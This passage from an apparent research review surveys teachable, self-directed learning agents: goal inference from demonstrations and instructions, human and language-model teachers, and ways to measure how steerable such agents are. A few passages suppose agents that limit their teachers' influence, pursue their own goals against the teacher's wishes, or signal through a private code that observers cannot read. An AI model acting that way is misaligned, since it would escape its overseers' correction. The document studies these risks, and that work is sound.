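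A simulated arm learns to throw a ball to different distances and heights, and to place it at different angles, which is harder because the arm has to come almost to a stop. The first of its three teachers can throw and the other two can place, but the learner misreads part of the third teacher's movements. The learner can explore alone, mimic a teacher's movement, or emulate a teacher by adopting the result the teacher achieved as a goal and finding its own way to reach it. Emulation is thus close to accepting a goal suggestion.

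For each region of goals and each way of learning, the learner computes

interest = average recent progress / cost

and usually chooses in proportion to interest. Exploring alone has a cost of 1 and asking a teacher a cost of 2, so a teacher has to produce twice as much progress to be equally attractive.

After 8,000 movements, the learner made smaller errors than learners that used only one of these methods. It seldom asked the throwing teacher about placing. It emulated the third teacher but seldom mimicked it, because the misreading affected the movements and not the results. It learned throwing quickly and relied less on teachers for it. Its share of solo exploration rose steadily as it learned.

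The researchers set the costs arbitrarily. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024), a later account of the framework, proposes that the costs should reflect teachers' availability and willingness to help. The experiment used fixed sets of recorded demonstrations instead of people, so it could not show whether anyone would tolerate the robot's requests.

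Teachers don't have to monitor a learner that asks for help, and the learner can avoid bad teachers. But the learner also decides when teachers can influence it. The third teacher lost influence because the learner made little progress by mimicking it, and a good teacher with an important but difficult goal could lose influence in the same way. As the learner came to rely on itself, all of its teachers also had fewer chances to redirect it.

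## Simulations in which the partner chooses demonstrations and instructions

A demonstration shows the learner only movements, so the learner has to infer their goal. In the three-block example, a teacher who moves the blue block to the green one also puts it near the red one, and the learner cannot tell which neighbour the teacher intended. GANGSTR does not have this problem because its partner gives it goals directly.

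In 2022, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues turned this example into an experiment with two simulated robot arms, one teaching and one learning. Both used GANGSTR's training method with three blocks, which allow 35 goals. The arms were controlled by neural networks that also had to learn to move the blocks, unlike the ideal partners in the mathematical models of teaching.

### How the learner infers a goal

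The learner works out how probable each goal g is, given a demonstration d, from its own policy:

P(g|d) ∝ P(g) · ∏ π(a_i|s_i, g)

The demonstration is a series of states s_i and actions a_i, and the prior P(g) is the same for every goal. For each goal, the learner calculates how likely it would have been to choose the teacher's action at each step if it had been pursuing that goal, and multiplies these probabilities. The goal with the highest product is the one for which the learner would have been most likely to act as the teacher did.

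Suppose a demonstration has three steps and there are two possible goals, equally likely at the start. At each step, the learner would have taken the teacher's action with probability 0.6 under the first goal and 0.3 under the second. The products over three steps are 0.216 and 0.027, so the first goal now has a probability of 0.89. Small differences compound over a long demonstration. If each action is 5 per cent more probable under one goal than the other, 100 steps produce odds of about 130 to 1. The learner can therefore become very sure of a goal because of a quirk in its own way of moving.

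This method needs no separate model of the teacher, but it makes the robot's understanding of a demonstration depend on its own skill. A beginner robot moves in much the same way whatever its goal, so it judges all 35 goals about equally probable. In the pyramid study, by contrast, children recognised a correct solution before they could build one. The robot could similarly use its built-in success function to check which goals the final arrangement satisfies, but the formula does not include that information.

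The researchers also trained a separate network to identify the goal of a demonstration. With 100 demonstrations per goal from the better of their two teachers, it was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the formula. With 1,000, it nearly matched the formula (82 against 85 per cent). Unlike the formula, which has to check every goal on a list, the network could in principle handle an unlimited range of goals.

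### A reward for being recognisable

The teacher trained first, until it could reach every goal. A naive teacher received no further training. Each time a pedagogical teacher succeeded, it also used the formula to infer its goal from its own movements, and it received an extra point if the inference was correct. Movements that could serve several goals earned less, so the teacher came to prefer movements that indicated a single goal. Training thus produced the difference between showing and doing that Ho and colleagues had described.

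The learner then trained with the finished teacher:

1. The teacher picks a goal at random from those the learner has already reached, and demonstrates it.
2. The learner infers a goal, and the teacher tells it whether it is right.
3. If it is right, the learner stores the demonstration in its replay buffer. If not, it discards the demonstration.
4. The learner tries to reach the goal it inferred, even if that was the wrong one, and stores the attempt.
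5. If it succeeds and can recognise the goal from its own movements, a pragmatic learner receives an extra point. A literal learner does not.

Half of the training data came from demonstrations and half from the learner's own attempts. Demonstrated behaviour earned four points, one more than the learner could get for arranging the blocks perfectly.

"Pragmatic" has a narrower meaning here than in the rational models. This learner develops distinct ways of moving for different goals, which makes the formula more accurate, but it does not reason about why the teacher chose one demonstration over another.

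An earlier toy experiment came closer to the rational models. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022), the tutor drew two balls from a bucket that held mostly purple ones. A pragmatic learner inferred that purple balls were useless because the tutor rarely drew them. The tutor could reach goal 1 by drawing orange twice, or pink and then orange. Drawing orange and then pink achieved goals 1 and 2 together. To show goal 1, a pedagogical tutor started with pink, because a first orange ball could have been a step toward either goal.

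### What the extra reward achieved

The pedagogical block-stacking teacher recognised its own goals 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 83.4 per cent for the naive teacher. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues then tested both teachers in situations where demonstrations could easily be ambiguous. Each teacher demonstrated two different goals from the same starting position, and the blocks could satisfy both goals at once. The naive teacher's two demonstrations achieved the same thing 64 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the pedagogical teacher's. The researchers drew these situations from a short list they had written by hand, so the 64 per cent figure does not apply to naive demonstrations in general.

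Each learner's score is the rate at which it inferred the teacher's goal multiplied by the rate at which it reached a goal when tested. The last three columns give this score for different numbers of demonstrations per goal.

| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred (100) | Goals reached (100) | Product (100) | Product (500) | Product (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 31% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
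| Pedagogical, literal | 50% | 63% | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69% | 89% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The product is meant to estimate how often the learner would both understand a demonstration and reach its goal. The estimate is exact only if the two abilities are independent. Since the learner infers goals through its own policy, it probably understands best the goals it can already reach, which would make the true rate higher than the product.

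With 100 demonstrations per goal, replacing a naive teacher and a literal learner with a pedagogical teacher and a pragmatic learner quadrupled the score, raising it by 0.47. Changing only the learner raised it by 0.37, and changing only the teacher raised it by 0.16. With 500 demonstrations, the two changes helped about equally. With 1,000, changing the teacher helped slightly more, and changing both raised the score by only 0.12.

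The learner's early effect is probably large partly because it discards every demonstration it misunderstands, so inferring more goals correctly leaves it with more demonstrations to train on. The extra point may also have helped by making success more rewarding. The comparison with literal learners can't separate these effects, because literal learners received no bonus of any kind.

One hundred demonstrations per goal is also a lot of teaching, 3,500 demonstrations in all for 35 goals. With only 10 per goal, no pair of teacher and learner mastered every goal. A learner with no demonstrations reached 90 per cent success on its own, though it took about twice as long as pragmatic learners with a pedagogical teacher. The literal learner with a naive teacher and 100 demonstrations per goal reached only 50 per cent. Demonstrations that the learner seldom understands may therefore be worse than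 none. The researchers suspected that the failures with very few demonstrations came from the fixed half-and-half mixture of training data, which makes the learner train on the same demonstrations repeatedly. The same problem could have held back the literal learner.

Adding direct imitation of the teacher's actions to the learner's training did not solve the problem either. The learner reached 52.5 per cent of goals but inferred only 2.3 per cent of them correctly, which is no better than guessing among the 35 goals. Imitation had changed the action probabilities that the formula relies on.

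### Instructions that fit more than one goal

Instructions can be just as ambiguous. In *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022), the robots had a plain red block, a plain blue block and a striped blue block. The learner could put any two blocks together, and each pair was a separate goal, making three in all. The teacher had to name each block by its colour or its texture, but not both. This allowed 14 instructions, six of which fitted more than one goal.

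| Goal | Instructions that fit it | Instructions that fit only it | Example of an unambiguous instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and striped blue together | 8 | 2 | "Put striped next to red" |
| Red and plain blue together | 7 | 3 | "Put plain next to plain" |
| Both blue blocks together | 7 | 3 | "Put blue next to blue" |

A naive teacher gave any instruction that fitted the goal, so it unambiguously identified the goal only 37 per cent of the time, assuming all goals came up equally often. A pedagogical teacher gave only instructions that fitted a single goal. The researchers built this rule into the pedagogical teacher, whereas the teacher in the demonstration experiment had to learn to avoid ambiguity.

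The learner inferred a goal from the instruction with the same kind of formula, using the probability that it would have chosen those words for each goal. It then restated the inferred goal in another instruction. The teacher interpreted this new instruction and told the learner whether it matched the original goal. The learner tried to move the blocks only after a match.

This check can fail when the learner's restatement is also ambiguous. Suppose a naive teacher wants the red block next to the plain blue one and says "Put blue next to red". The learner takes this to mean the striped blue block and replies "Put red next to blue". The teacher thinks this reply is slightly more likely to mean the plain blue block (probability 8/15), so the teacher may confirm the wrong goal.

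When the teacher rejected a restatement, a pragmatic learner lowered its probability of using that sentence for that goal by 0.1, then rescaled the rest. Since a goal with eight possible sentences starts with a probability of 0.125 for each, a single rejection almost rules a sentence out. The learner uses the same probabilities to interpret instructions, so it also becomes less likely to infer that goal when it hears the sentence from the teacher. It thus gradually adopts the teacher's usage.

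The results follow the same pattern as those for demonstrations, though the paper plots them without giving exact figures. The naive teacher with a literal learner did worst, making the teacher pedagogical or the learner pragmatic helped, and doing both worked best. Misunderstandings kept accumulating at a constant rate for literal learners, but eventually stopped for the pragmatic learner with a pedagogical teacher.

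The researchers also tried teachers who preferred to mention colour or texture. Literal learners could not use this preference, but pragmatic learners learned it and did almost as well as with a pedagogical teacher. The preference cannot have been absolute, because a teacher who mentioned only colours would describe two of the three goals in the same words. The experiment suggests that a learner can compensate for a teacher who is consistent but not especially careful, which is useful if the teacher is a person with fixed habits of speech.

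### Showing compared with telling

In *Enhancing Agent Communication and Learning through Action and Language*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2023) used the three-block robots to compare demonstrations with instructions. Demonstrations went into the learner's replay buffer as before, while instructions gave the learner a series of subgoals to practise. The scores measure the area under the learning curve, so a learner scores higher if it improves sooner or performs better at the end.

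| Signals | Naive teacher, literal learner | Pedagogical teacher, pragmatic learner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 28.8 | 35.7 | 6.9 |
| Instructions only | 28.3 | 30.6 | 2.3 |
| Demonstrations, then instructions | 34.3 | 36.2 | 1.9 |
| Instructions, then demonstrations | 31.2 | 34.2 | 3.0 |

The paper reports an average gain of 2 points from pedagogy and pragmatism, but the four gains in its table average about 3.5. The gain with demonstrations is at least twice as large as any other and accounts for much of that higher average.

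The paper also concludes that using both kinds of signal, in either order, beats using one. That is true for naive teachers with literal learners. For pedagogical teachers with pragmatic learners, demonstrations alone scored 35.7, higher than the 34.2 for instructions followed by demonstrations. Demonstrations followed by instructions scored highest, but only half a point above demonstrations alone, and the paper gives no error bars. Starting with demonstrations looks better than starting with instructions, since it scored higher for both pairs. The case for adding instructions is weak when the demonstrations are clear and the learner is good at interpreting them.

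*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used demonstrations and instructions together so that each could clarify the other, whereas the learner in the earlier experiments received one and then the other. If a person says only "Stay away" while guiding a robot arm around a laptop, a language model compares the path with the shortest one and infers that the person means the laptop. The detour is informative because it is unnecessary, as when a pedagogical teacher moves the green block instead of the blue one. In simulation, the model recovered the intended meaning of 76.4 per cent of the ambiguous instructions, which improved the robot's predictions of which movements a person would prefer. The full method, which also teaches the robot to ignore irrelevant details, worked on a real arm with demonstrations from two experts.

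### What the learner counts as success

As in *Help Me Explore*, the teachers in the block experiments did not change the designers' test of whether the blocks matched a goal. Their signals changed only which goal the learner tried to reach, and a learner that misunderstood a demonstration still practised a genuine goal, though not the one the teacher intended.

For the pedagogical teacher and pragmatic learner in the demonstration experiments, the best result was to reach the goal in a way that also revealed what it was. If such behavior also revealed the goal to human observers, it could help with steering, because a person who can see early what a robot is trying to do has time to stop it.

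But the robot awarded itself the extra point when it recognised its own goal, and no person took part. In principle, it could earn the point with a private code, such as always twitching left on the way to one goal and right on the way to another, and an observer would learn nothing. However, literal learners, which trained separately from the teacher, inferred 50 per cent of goals from pedagogical demonstrations and 31 per cent from naive ones, which suggests that at least some of the clarity carried over to another robot. That robot had the same body and design as the teacher.

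*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) traces the idea of legible robot motion to Anca Dragan and colleagues, who proposed choosing a robot's path to maximise the chance that observers infer its goal correctly. The paper extends this idea to robots that help a person steer, which should reveal their estimate of the person's goal and how certain it is. A teachable agent has its own goals and beliefs about its teacher's goals, so it might need to reveal both.

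### A teacher with advantages that people lack

The simulated teacher in the demonstration experiment chose its movements according to which goal it would itself infer from them. The researchers acknowledged that it had no model of the particular learner. It had direct access to the goal the learner had inferred, and always told the learner correctly whether that goal was right. A human teacher would have to work out the inferred goal from the robot's behaviour, and might give incorrect feedback. The simulated teacher and learner also shared a short, fixed list of goals.

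The same group addressed the first limitation in *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind*. The teacher watches a learner look for a coloured key and open the matching door in a small grid. It infers the learner's target colour and how far the learner can see, then chooses a demonstration for a larger grid, with a penalty for longer demonstrations. When the teacher saw a whole episode and had the learner's decision rule, its choices were about as useful to learners with limited sight as those of a teacher with complete information.

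When the teacher saw only ten actions and had a rough model of how the learner decided, the benefit of its demonstrations fell by about 100 per cent for the most short-sighted learners and 75 per cent for slightly less short-sighted ones. Choosing one demonstration that suited learners reasonably well on average worked better in this case, so using a poor model of the learner can be worse than using none.

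Recent work gives the learner more responsibility for keeping the teacher informed. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), people taught a program a rule for sorting cards. When the program detected that a teacher was probably mistaken about what it had learned, it told the teacher which rule they seemed to be teaching and which alternative it had not ruled out. In data from 30 people, these messages led teachers to give more informative examples. The learner that restates an instruction gives the teacher only its best guess, so the teacher cannot tell which other goals the learner has not ruled out.

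Several people may also teach the same robot without knowing what the others have taught. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, studied this with a learner that must learn what a person values. The teacher shows it two pieces of behaviour and says which is better. If the learner chooses the pairs, it can expect to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities each time, because it does not have the answer in advance, whereas a teacher who knows the answer can choose a pair that rules out three quarters.

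In their simulations, a teacher with an accurate picture of the learner needed about half as many rounds as a learner that chose its own questions. When four teachers took turns, they lost part of this advantage because they repeated lessons the learner had already had. The learner recovered some of the loss by telling each teacher whatever would best correct that teacher's picture of it. In a study with 101 people, the learner ended up with a more accurate idea of the goal when it gave such corrections than when it gave plain summaries of its beliefs. But the corrections did not make the participants' own teaching more effective than the summaries did.

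Signals shared between goals remain a problem. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's fast method for pragmatic robots stops without an answer if the person's best signal is the same for two goals. Real demonstrations may be easier to learn from in one respect. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* reports that people who guided a robot's arm by hand gave more regular demonstrations than expert robots did, and that this helped the learner generalise.

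### How autotelic is the learner?

The two-ball paper calls its learner autotelic and teachable, but in the ball and block experiments the teacher chooses the goal for each lesson. The learner has some influence in the demonstration experiment with blocks, because the teacher picks only from goals the learner has already reached. The learner never decides what to practise next, and it pursues a goal other than the teacher's only when it has misunderstood the teacher.

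This learner is not autotelic during training by Colas and colleagues' definition, which requires an agent to select its own goals. GANGSTR, on which it is based, chooses its own goals when it practises alone. With a teacher in charge, the learner is closer to an interactive reinforcement learner, which takes its goals from a tutor. Nguyen and Oudeyer's learner, which decides when and whom to ask for help, is more independent. So is the robot in *Teach and Grow* (2026), which can ask for a demonstration when a subgoal is ambiguous or carry on without one, though it then needs more trials.

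Recent work on correcting a teacher's model of the learner does not fill this gap, because its learners only try to find out what the teacher wants. An autotelic learner would also have to decide whether to pursue that goal. In the block experiments, the learner adopts the teacher's goal as soon as it understands it, so better communication always makes the learner more obedient. Even with better communication, an agent with its own goals could know exactly what its teacher wants and still do something else.

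## Studies of people and language models as teachers

The simulated teachers in the block experiments gave clear signals because researchers had programmed or trained them to. A person teaching a robot might do the task in the usual way, or help in a way that the robot's model of teaching does not predict. Experiments show that many people, but by no means all, adapt their signals to a learner.

### People who show and people who do

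Ho and colleagues tested their model of showing in two online experiments with 60 people each. In the first, participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers paid one group for reaching the right goal, and the other according to how well a partner who did not know the goal performed after seeing the participant's moves.

For two of the goals, the model predicted which direction a person would enter from to make the goal clear. People who were showing entered from that direction an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people who were showing changed direction more often on the way, perhaps to signal that they were heading straight for it.

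The second experiment used the grid of safe and dangerous coloured tiles. All the participants knew which colours were safe. Those doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it crossed a greater variety of safe colours. The showing group also went back an average of 1.38 times to squares they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for the doing group. Both groups won about the same number of points. The task did not penalise extra steps, so the experiment could not measure how much people would give up to teach.

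These demonstrations also helped human learners. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues presented 464 of them to other people, who judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been trying to teach. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14, but it raised their confidence about as much as a real teaching demonstration did.

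### When a robot expects to be taught

A robot that expects teaching could have the same problem. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is safer for a robot to assume that people are teaching or that they are only doing the task. They began with a proof that covers any game in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff U:

U(teaching person, pragmatic robot) ≥ U(teaching person, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teaching person, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teaching person, pragmatic robot)

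The first step holds because the pragmatic robot is, by definition, the best response to a person who teaches. The second holds because a person teaches to improve the literal robot's results. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a person who does not teach. Therefore, when the robot and person are mismatched, a literal robot with a person who teaches never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a person who does not. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is more robust.

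A designer chooses the robot but not the person, so the proof does not settle which robot to build. That depends on how much each mistake loses with a given person. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example, each mistake loses 20 percentage points, so the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than half of its users take account of how it interprets them.

The human data are stronger evidence for the literal robot. Milli and Dragan gave each robot the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment and had it guess which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct. The literal robot did better with people who were only doing the task. It also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was too small to be statistically reliable. By contrast, the pragmatic robot had done better in simulations with ideal teachers.

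Part of the explanation is that people vary. The model of a person teaching was the better description of only 70.0 per cent of the people asked to teach. The rest behaved more like people doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

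As a remedy, Milli and Dragan tried giving the robot a more realistic model of people, in which a person sometimes teaches and sometimes just does the task. The model predicted people's moves far better, but the robot's guesses about their goals did not improve. They give a small example of how this can happen. Suppose people use an ambiguous signal once when they want goal 1 and twice when they want goal 2, and use every other signal for only one goal. To infer the goal, a robot needs to know that the ambiguous signal more often means goal 2. Knowing how common the other signals are doesn't help, because each of them identifies a goal by itself.

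In the example, one model is accurate for the common signals but treats the ambiguous one as uninformative. It gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that a second model does. But the second model, which is accurate for the ambiguous signal, gives the true goals a higher joint probability (0.148 against 0.125). Choosing the model that best predicts human teachers' behaviour may therefore make a robot worse at inferring their goals.

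### When to instruct and when to explain what matters

A teacher who uses words must also choose what kind of message to give. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), 99 people acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A mushroom's colour and pattern determined its value, which only the guides knew. For each tourist, a guide could either name a mushroom to pick or give the value of one feature, such as "spotted is worth 1". Sumers and colleagues call the second kind of message a description. Unlike the descriptions IMAGINE receives, which report what it has just done, these state how much a feature is worth.

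The guide could see the tourist's first patch of mushrooms. Some tourists stopped there, while others went on to one or three further patches that the guide could not see. If H is the total number of patches, the model values a message at

U = (1/H)·U_present + (1 − 1/H)·U_future

where U_present is the reward the message should bring at the visible patch and U_future is the average reward it should bring at an unknown one. For a tourist with one patch, an instruction is hard to beat. At a later patch that lacks the named mushroom it is useless, while information about a feature still applies. When H is 4, the unknown patches carry three quarters of the weight.

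The guides behaved much as the model predicts. They favoured instructions for tourists with one patch and feature values for other tourists, and 96 of the 99 guides used both. But they were more honest than the model predicts, regularly giving a feature's true value when an exaggerated one would have led the tourist to a better choice.

Sumers and colleagues then fed the 2,772 messages to several simulated learners and computed the average reward each would earn at future patches.

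| How the learner interprets the message | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 |
| Assuming a fixed number of patches | 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the number |
| Knowing the true number of patches | 0.93 |
| Inferring the number from the message | 0.94 |

The last learner treats an instruction as a sign that the guide is thinking mainly of the visible patch, so it generalises cautiously from the instruction. Unlike in the coloured-tile study, reasoning about the teacher helped here when the teachers were real people. One likely reason is that the learner did not commit to a single assumption about what the teacher was trying to do.

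An autotelic agent spends much of its time practising alone, so these results suggest that telling it what is valuable helps more than telling it what to do next. However, a mistake about value could also do more lasting damage.

### Working out what a learner does not know

To give good advice, a teacher also needs to know what the learner doesn't know. In *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, Harootonian, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge this. In their task, a learner moves down a diagram of circles joined by links, collecting the points in each circle it visits. The learner knows only some of the links and takes the best path it knows. The teacher sees the whole diagram and one path the learner has taken, and can reveal one link to the learner.

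In one example from the instructions, the learner passes through circles worth 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. The second circle also has a link to a circle worth 3. A learner that knew about this link would have used it, so the teacher can infer that this learner doesn't know about it. Revealing the link raises the learner's total to 6.

The best possible teacher, called Bayes-optimal, makes this kind of inference for every link. It values revealing link x at

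U(x) = Σ_K P(K|path)·[V(K + x) − V(K)]

Each K is a set of links the learner might know, P(K|path) is its probability given the path, and V(K) is the most points the learner can earn with those links. A much easier method is to add the points at the two ends of each link and reveal the link with the highest total. In the example, this heuristic picks the same link as the Bayes-optimal teacher. But if the learner had used that link to reach the circle worth 3 after a poor start, the heuristic would still pick it, and the learner would gain nothing.

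Some people chose links as if they were inferring what the learner lacked, which psychologists call mentalizing, while others followed the points. The same person could shift between the two. After practising on diagrams where following the points worked, people did it more and then taught worse on diagrams where it failed. When, before choosing a link to teach, people were asked to mark three that the learner probably did not know, they chose better, and the improvement lasted after the researchers stopped asking. Asking them to mark the links next to the highest points instead made them more likely to follow the points.

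People can thus model a learner but often avoid the effort. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned the brains of 28 people as they chose examples to teach someone how to answer multiple-choice questions. Consistent with an ability to model learners, brain areas used in thinking about other minds represented what the learner believed. Teachers' tendency to avoid the effort is a problem for a pragmatic robot, because it would assume that its teacher had chosen a link carefully when the teacher had picked it for the points.

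### Language models on the same task

In their 2026 study, Harootonian and colleagues gave the same task and diagrams to a dozen language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Each simulated teacher gave advice 40 times and got no feedback on whether it had worked. For nine of the models, performance varied across the diagrams much as people's did.

Most models scored near the top of the human range, and the Bayes-optimal teacher best explained most of their choices. Results for a few, including o3-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were more mixed, as they were for people. One possible reason for the difference is that people try to save the effort of inferring what a learner knows, while language models may not have a comparable constraint.

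The marking exercise that helped people did not reliably help the models. When asked what the learner did not know, the models marked sensible links, but they then taught no better on the test diagrams. Marking the links next to high points sometimes made their teaching worse. These models appear able to diagnose a learner well without using the diagnosis to choose a lesson.

A good fit to the Bayes-optimal teacher also doesn't prove that a model represents the learner's knowledge. The model could have learned a complicated rule that maps paths and points directly to good advice. Testing it on diagrams designed to make such rules fail, or with learners that don't always take the best path they know, would help to distinguish the two.

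### A teacher that tests its student

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Teaching the Harness*, had a language model study a particular student before teaching it. The student is another language model working through a harness, the software that gives it tools and limits how many actions it may take. The teacher cannot change the model or the harness and can only write skills, which are short procedures that the student receives as advice.

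Their method, Student-Aware Teaching, works in rounds:

1. The student attempts a set of tasks.
2. The teacher updates a profile of what the student can do, along with hypotheses about why it fails.
3. It tests these hypotheses with probes, such as the same stock-taking task with more and more items.
4. It writes up to three skills for the failures it has diagnosed.
5. Each skill enters the student's library only if the student does better with it than without it on one to four similar tasks.

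The comparison teacher also wrote skills from failed attempts and had to pass the same test, but it kept no profile and ran no probes. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 taught DeepSeek-V4-Flash for four rounds. The researchers repeated this four times, with 120 test attempts in each run. The table gives the average success rates.

| Tasks | Untaught | Teacher without a profile | Student-Aware Teaching |
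|---|---|---|---|
| File handling by typed commands | 53.13% | 62.50% | 71.88% |
| Restocking an inventory | 70.83% | 76.04% | 86.46% |
| Arithmetic | 80.21% | 86.46% | 84.38% |
| Python programming | 92.71% | 87.50% | 94.79% |
| Multi-stage file work | 78.13% | 92.71% | 94.79% |
| All tasks | 75.00% | 81.04% | 86.46% |

Student-Aware Teaching beat the other teacher in every run, but the margin ranged from 0.83 percentage points, equal to a single test attempt, to 10. It helped most where the student was likely to run out of actions or overlook part of its surroundings. In arithmetic, where the student mainly needs the right formula, the profile gave no advantage.

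A student profile can change the lesson, as it did with a smaller pair of models. Qwen3-14B was teaching Qwen3-8B, which had twice run out of actions while restocking. Probes showed that the student succeeded with two items and failed with five or more, so the teacher wrote a skill that began by fetching all the stock levels in one query. The teacher without a profile told the student to check the items one at a time. The student's success rate at restocking was 92 per cent when the teacher had a profile, zero when it did not, and 8 per cent without any teaching.

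Liu and Wu tested the effect of a wrong profile by giving the teacher one of two false ones and preventing it from making corrections. One described the student as a leading model that hardly needed to consider action limits, and the other as a tiny model that needed exhaustive guidance. None of the 48 skills written under these profiles passed the test for entering the library. Final success was 75.0 and 79.2 per cent, about the same as for an untaught student. The errors wasted the teaching but did little harm, because the teacher had to show that each lesson worked before the student could keep it. In the key-and-door simulations, which had no such test, a poor model of the learner could be worse than none. Liu and Wu's false profiles were extreme, though, and a slightly wrong one might produce plausible but unhelpful skills that pass the test.

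The main comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of modelling the student, because the teacher with a profile also gathered extra evidence through its probes. Swapping the skill libraries between models gives some further support for that benefit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time with the skills written for it and 83.3 per cent with those written for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's success rate fell by only 3.3 points after the swap, but it had less room to improve.

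### What remains when the teacher leaves

Liu and Wu also tested saved skill libraries without the teacher. Across three libraries, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept an average gain of 5.6 points when it chose its own skills from a menu, 8.6 when a program matched skills to the type of task, and 11.1 when it received all of them. This resembles internalization because the student keeps using the teacher's guidance without the teacher. But the guidance is stored in a file outside the model, where a person can read, correct or delete it.

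The best way to deliver the skills depended on the student. Qwen3-8B never chose a skill from the menu in 120 attempts, so the menu didn't help it. Its success rose by 15 points when the same library was provided automatically. Qwen2.5-7B gained 8.3 points when it chose skills itself but lost 14.2 when it received all of them. The weakest student, Qwen3-1.7B, did not improve under any teacher, while the strongest gained at most five points and did about as well without a profile. Teaching most helped students that could follow a procedure but had not found it themselves.

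Whether the teacher must be separate from the student is less clear. In a small exploratory test, a student that wrote its own skills gained 9.7 points. With skills that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote from the same information, the gain was only 1.4 points larger, a difference of one success in 72 attempts.

By contrast, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent's First Day*, found that help improved an agent's performance far more than self-practice did. Their benchmark, Trainee-Bench, makes the agent an intern at a simulated company, where it must find instructions and passwords by reading files and questioning colleagues. On a selection of hard tasks, GPT-4o passed 24 per cent of the checkpoints on average. Hints written by the researchers raised this to 83 per cent, while repeated rounds of learning from its own experience added only four percentage points.

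In a separate test, agents received feedback on one day's work and then did similar tasks the next day. GPT-4o's overall score fell from 0.42 to 0.36, and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33. Both improved slightly on hard tasks but got worse on easy ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that the agents often failed at a different point on the second day, so the first day's lessons were irrelevant or misleading.

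The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of help. Liu and Wu's student could discover a better procedure by trying it out, and a test then removed bad procedures. The hints in Trainee-Bench gave the agent insights into the tasks it was attempting, so they measure how much it was missing rather than how much it had learned. GPT-4o, released in 2024, also performed weakly on the benchmark, completing 13 per cent of all tasks. The newer GLM-5 completed 45 per cent and might need the hints less.

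### Learners that might want something else

None of the learners in these studies chose its own goals. The tourists wanted valuable mushrooms, the learner in the diagrams wanted points, and the language models worked on assigned tasks. Their teachers could therefore attribute every shortfall to a lack of knowledge or ability.

An autotelic learner might pass up a reward because it is pursuing another goal. Suppose a teacher in the diagram task initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the learner knows the link to the circle worth 3, and the learner then skips that link. If learners only want points, the teacher can conclude that this one doesn't know the link. But if one in five learners has another goal and would skip the link whether or not it knew it, there is still a one in six chance that this learner knows it. If half of all learners have other goals, the chance is one in three.

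The teacher could find out by revealing the link and watching whether the learner takes it, as a learner that wanted points now would. However, the people teaching with diagrams, the demonstrators on the coloured tiles and the mushroom guides never saw the results of their teaching.

Liu and Wu's teacher did see results, but it kept a skill only if an outside program confirmed that the student had done better on an assigned task. With an autotelic agent, someone would have to choose between the agent's standard of success and the teacher's. A lesson that served only the teacher's goals would look useless by the agent's standard. But if the teacher's standard applied, the teacher could discard a good lesson just because the agent was busy with something else.

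## Evidence on whether teaching makes self-directed agents easier to steer

When a teacher's goals differ from those of a self-directed agent, teaching is useful only if it can change which goals the agent pursues. Steerability here covers at least four abilities. Suppose a household robot has set itself the goals of stacking plates and glasses. Its owner may want it to start folding towels (adoption), spend more time on plates and less on glasses (shifting), or stop stacking glasses (dropping). She will also want the change to last when she is out (persistence).

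Researchers could test each ability separately:

- **Adoption:** signal a goal that the agent would not otherwise pursue, and see whether it does.
- **Shifting:** favour one of two goals the agent already has, and compare how much it practises each before and after.
- **Dropping:** withdraw a goal, and count how often the agent still chooses it or brings about the same outcome on the way to something else.
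- **Persistence:** repeat the measurements after the partner has left.

The experiments on IMAGINE, DECSTR and GANGSTR had other purposes, but their designs and results settle some of these questions.

| Agent | Adoption | Shifting | Dropping | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | Yes, once it has achieved the goal by itself | No | No | Keeps the goals and skills |
| DECSTR | Yes, by instruction after training | Not tested | No | Not tested |
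| GANGSTR | Yes, at once | Yes, towards suggestions it has failed at | No | Until it masters the suggestion |

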